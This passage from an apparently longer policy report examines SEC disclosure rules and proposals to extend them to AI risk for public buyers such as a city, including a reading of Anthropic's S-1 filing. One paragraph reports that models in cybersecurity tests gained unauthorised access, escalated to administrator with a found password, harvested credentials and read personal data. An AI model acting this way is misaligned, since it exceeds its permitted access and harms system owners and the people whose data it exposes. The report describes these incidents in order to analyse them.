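Since 2005 the SEC has required companies to list their main risks in the annual report. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) found that annual reports became longer, more repetitive and less specific between 1996 and 2013. Three topics, including risk disclosures, accounted for nearly all the growth in length.

A company has good reason to write this way, because if it warns of every conceivable problem, an investor will find it harder to sue later over withheld information. But a general warning can mislead. In October 2024 the SEC fined the technology company Unisys $4 million, partly because it had described cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk when it knew that intruders had already entered its systems twice.

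Specific statements are more useful than general ones. Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu (2016) measured how often companies' risk sections contained names, places, dates and amounts. Share prices reacted more to the more specific sections, and analysts assessed those companies' risks better. Tawei Wang, Karthik Kannan and Jackie Rees Ulmer (2013) studied disclosures of security risks and found that companies that described what they were doing about a risk were less likely to appear in later news of a breach. This doesn't prove that writing about defences improves them, because companies with good security probably have more to write about.

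Strauss and colleagues cite an analysis in which 56% of the 500 largest American companies named AI as a risk in their 2024 annual reports. They also cite an academic study that found only superficial boilerplate about AI in the reports of Netflix, Motorola and Salesforce. A common form with a field headed "Describe your AI risks" would probably get the same kind of boilerplate from less experienced writers.

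### The SEC's cybersecurity rule

The closest precedent for AI security is a rule that the SEC adopted in July 2023. It requires a company to report a cybersecurity incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. The company must describe what happened, when and on what scale, and how it has affected or will probably affect the business. Item 106 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules for the written parts of filings, also requires the company to explain each year how it manages cybersecurity risks and which directors and managers oversee them.

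The four business days start when the company decides that the incident is material, which can be well after it discovers the incident. If a company discovers an incident on Monday 2 March and decides on Friday 20 March that it is material, its report is due on Thursday 26 March, 24 days after the discovery. The company must decide "without unreasonable delay", but that leaves time to investigate. Under the terms proposed for product C, Cedar would have had to report a harmful event to the city by 5 March. A shareholder can only sell shares in response to a report, but the city can switch off the agent, so it needs the faster deadline.

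Strauss and colleagues write that the rule, combined with strong enforcement, "seems to have worked". They think companies now disclose incidents faster and more comparably, and appear to spend more on the problem. They don't measure this against the years before the rule, so it is an informed impression. The early filings also caused some confusion because companies used Item 1.05 for incidents they had not judged material. In May 2024, Erik Gerding, the SEC official in charge of company filings, asked them to report those incidents under a different item because investors might otherwise mistake a minor incident for a serious one.

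Five banking and securities associations want the SEC to repeal both Item 1.05 and Item 106. In May 2025 they petitioned it to drop Item 1.05, arguing, as LexBlog reported, that public reports conflict with confidential ones that companies already make. They criticised Item 106 in SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), complaining that it singles out one kind of risk, takes staff away from defence and gives attackers a "roadmap". They also report that companies' descriptions of their committees and processes have become similar and tell investors little.

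The groups represent companies that have to write these statements, and two of their complaints are in tension. They object that the statements help attackers and that the statements are becoming alike, but the more alike the statements become, the less an attacker can learn about any one company. The complaint about similarity is still credible, because it matches the research on boilerplate. SIFMA suggests that companies may even be copying their competitors' security arrangements to have something similar to report.

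SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda has a related worry and wants a simpler Item 106 that does not risk "shaming or indirectly compelling companies to change practices", according to BCLP's *SEC soliciting comments on potential deregulation of public company disclosures*. This is a reasonable concern for a securities regulator, since the SEC's job is to inform investors, not to run companies' security. A buyer, however, would welcome a disclosure form that shamed its vendors into better practices, as long as they improved the product and not just the description.

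The rule was still in force in late 2026, but its future is uncertain. In January the SEC announced a review of Regulation S-K to spare investors what Taft's *SEC Releases Statement on Reforming Regulation S-K Disclosure Requirements* calls an "avalanche of immaterial information". The proposal that followed on 13 November concerns executive pay, as Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) explains, and does not change the cybersecurity requirements. Still, the federal software attestation disappeared quickly, and buyers who plan to rely on these filings could lose them too.

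### Extending the rule to AI

The AI Disclosures Project wants the SEC to do for AI what it did for cybersecurity. The SEC would first publish guidance on which AI events are material under current rules. It would then add an AI incident item to Form 8-K and an AI section to the annual report. That section would cover how the company uses AI, who oversees it, how the company tests its systems and which outside models it depends on. Companies would label the main facts with machine-readable tags so that analysts could compare them.

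Under the proposal, a company would report incidents based on their effect on the business. A failure that mispriced loans would count, as would losing access to another company's model, but changing a model would not. The cybersecurity rule defines an incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" and so, like FISMA's definition, may miss harm caused by an authorised agent. An AI item based on effects would cover such harm if it was material to investors.

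Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 Form 8-K filings about AI from 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025 to show that companies disclose too little. Most filings concerned commercial matters such as partnerships and financial results, and safety problems rarely appeared. A small language model classified the tone of 7,440 filings and rated 4,952 of them, about two-thirds, as positive. Many filings used a voluntary catch-all item, which the researchers take as a sign that companies don't know where AI events belong.

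These figures show what companies talk about, but not how much they leave out. Good news might also dominate filings about other subjects, which the researchers did not compare. There may also have been few AI failures large enough to matter to investors. The researchers describe lawsuits over misleading AI claims as rising almost exponentially, although they count 7 in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 for part of 2025.

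The proposal faced two practical obstacles when it appeared in October 2025. The political obstacle remains. In December 2025 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, declined to require specific disclosures about AI, saying that the general rules already cover whatever is material. The other obstacle was that OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies, which don't have to file these reports. A 2012 law had raised the number of shareholders at which a company must start reporting from 500 to 2,000, or 500 who don't meet the SEC's tests of wealth or income, and had excluded employees who receive shares as pay from the count. A fund that pools many investors' money counts as one shareholder. The proposal would count the investors behind such funds and limit how much a company can raise privately, for example to $1 billion, before it has to report.

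### What Anthropic's filing adds

A year later, without any such change in the law, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before its first public offering, is dated 26 October. The cover carries the standard warning that the SEC has not judged whether the contents are accurate or adequate. The phrase "as filed with the SEC" in a sales presentation therefore does not mean that the SEC has endorsed the contents.

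Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts more than 90 pages of risk factors in the company's IPO filing. They run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent, and would take more than four and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. Anthropic warns that AI could pose existential risks to humanity and that models are becoming harder to monitor. It also discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed system settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight.

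Mills calls the filing unusually candid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays down both the danger and what it would give up for safety, to sound like a normal business. Both can be right, because a filing can be more candid than other companies' filings but more guarded than the same company's other writing. Mowshowitz also finds most of the document repetitive, with a few very important parts, which is roughly what a procurement officer would face.

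If product B's vendor had built its document assistant on one of Anthropic's models, the city would learn some useful things from the filing but would have to ask more about each.

| Subject | What investors learn | What the city would still need to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Four models entered outside systems during tests | Did our product use any of those models, and what has the vendor changed? |
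| Oversight | People may be unable to keep up with what models do | What does the vendor log, and who reviews it? |
| Data | Keeping customers' data has caused difficulties with the Fable model | How long does anyone keep our employees' questions and files? |
| Finances | Computing commitments of about $750 billion, some with minimum payments | How much notice would we get if the developer withdrew the model or raised its price? |

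The last row matters because buyers seldom know whether a model's developer can pay its bills, and a product built on that model may fail if it can't. But the developer's filing contains nothing about the search service that decides which personnel files a clerk can read, because another company wrote that service. Many vendors are also too small ever to file with the SEC. Neither the present rules nor the changes that the AI Disclosures Project proposes would affect Cedar, which has 40 customers.

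The city also couldn't sue under securities law over a false filing, as buyers of Anthropic's shares can, because it buys only the company's products.

### Dollars and attack rates

Every figure in a company's accounts is an amount of money, so an accountant can add the value of a building to the value of a patent and subtract the debts. Security has no such common unit, so adding a 0.5% chance that an assistant reveals a forbidden file to a 2% chance that an agent obeys a hidden instruction gives a meaningless total. Converting both to expected losses in dollars would help only if the vendor knew what each buyer's files were worth and how often attackers would try.

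However, money makes accounts look more uniform than they are. If a company buys servers for $100,000 and expects them to last five years, it may record a cost of $20,000 a year. A competitor that expects the same servers to last ten years may record $10,000. Investors can compare the two figures only because the companies must disclose their method. Security disclosure could work the same way for one question at a time. If every vendor of an email agent reports its injection tests in the same way, buyers can compare the vendors on that question. They still can't combine the answers to different questions into a meaningful security score, because the answers have no common unit.

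### When attackers read the disclosure

A competitor may gain an advantage from reading a company's accounts, but it can't use them to break in. Attackers take an interest in security disclosures. In November 2023, a month before companies had to start filing incident reports, the ransomware gang AlphV complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had not reported the attack. The gang evidently hoped the new rule would pressure victims to pay. SIFMA adds that naming the officers in charge of security helps criminals impersonate them.

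The SEC anticipated part of the problem. A company can leave out technical details that would get in the way of its response, and the US Attorney General can delay a report that would endanger national security or public safety. Procurement has an advantage over finance here, because a vendor can tell one city about an unfixed weakness in confidence, within the limits of public records law. A listed company generally can't give important information to some shareholders before others, so it has to tell everyone or no one.

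### Reports that go out of date

A large company has 60 days after the end of its financial year to file its annual report, so just before the next report appears, the latest available description is up to 14 months old. A vendor that changes its model every three months may have changed it four times since that description was written. A test of the old model may have no bearing on the product the city now uses, whereas old accounts, though out of date, still record what the company earned that year.

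Financial disclosure already addresses this, because companies file Form 8-K reports when certain events occur rather than on fixed dates. The change notices and yearly confirmation suggested for Cedar work in much the same way. Strauss and colleagues go a little further, proposing that companies watch for unusual movements in measures such as jailbreak rates and decide whether each one is important enough to report. A vendor that already collects such figures for its own monitoring could share them with customers at little extra cost. But nobody can examine a new model thoroughly in four days, whereas an outside auditor has months to examine a year's accounts.

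### Investors and buyers want different facts

Materiality to investors is the wrong test for deciding what a buyer should hear. Suppose a flaw in a developer's model let fraudsters steal $50,000 from each of 40 cities. If the developer made $4 billion a year in profit, the total loss of $2 million would equal 0.05% of that profit, and a reasonable investor might not care unless the news frightened other customers away. For a city that had paid $400,000 for its agent, the loss would equal an eighth of the price. Conversely, a dispute over a data centre lease could move the developer's share price without affecting the security of any product.

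But securities law can apply to statements that a company makes to its customers. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to get into its customers' networks. A federal judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024 but let the SEC pursue its claim about a "Security Statement" on the company's website. The statement was written mainly for customers, but investors could also read it and be misled by a falsehood in it. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, before trial, so no court decided whether the company had committed fraud. Still, a listed vendor takes a legal risk if it publishes false answers to a common form. The city can also compare a listed vendor's answers with its SEC filings, and ask for an explanation if the form lists no incidents but a recent Form 8-K describes one.

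Insurers could narrow the gap further because they have money at stake, as investors do, and care about small losses, as buyers do. Suppose one insurer covers 500 cities with email agents, and each has a 2% chance a year of losing $50,000. A developer's shareholders would not notice a single loss, but the insurer expects to pay $500,000 a year. It therefore has a reason to demand test results and to charge less for an agent whose database enforces approvals. Tomei and colleagues see cyber insurance as a precedent, and give the example of commercial property owners who install new roofs to get better terms. They also warn that many products share the same models, so one failure can produce many claims at once. If a single email worked against all 500 agents, the insurer would owe $25 million.
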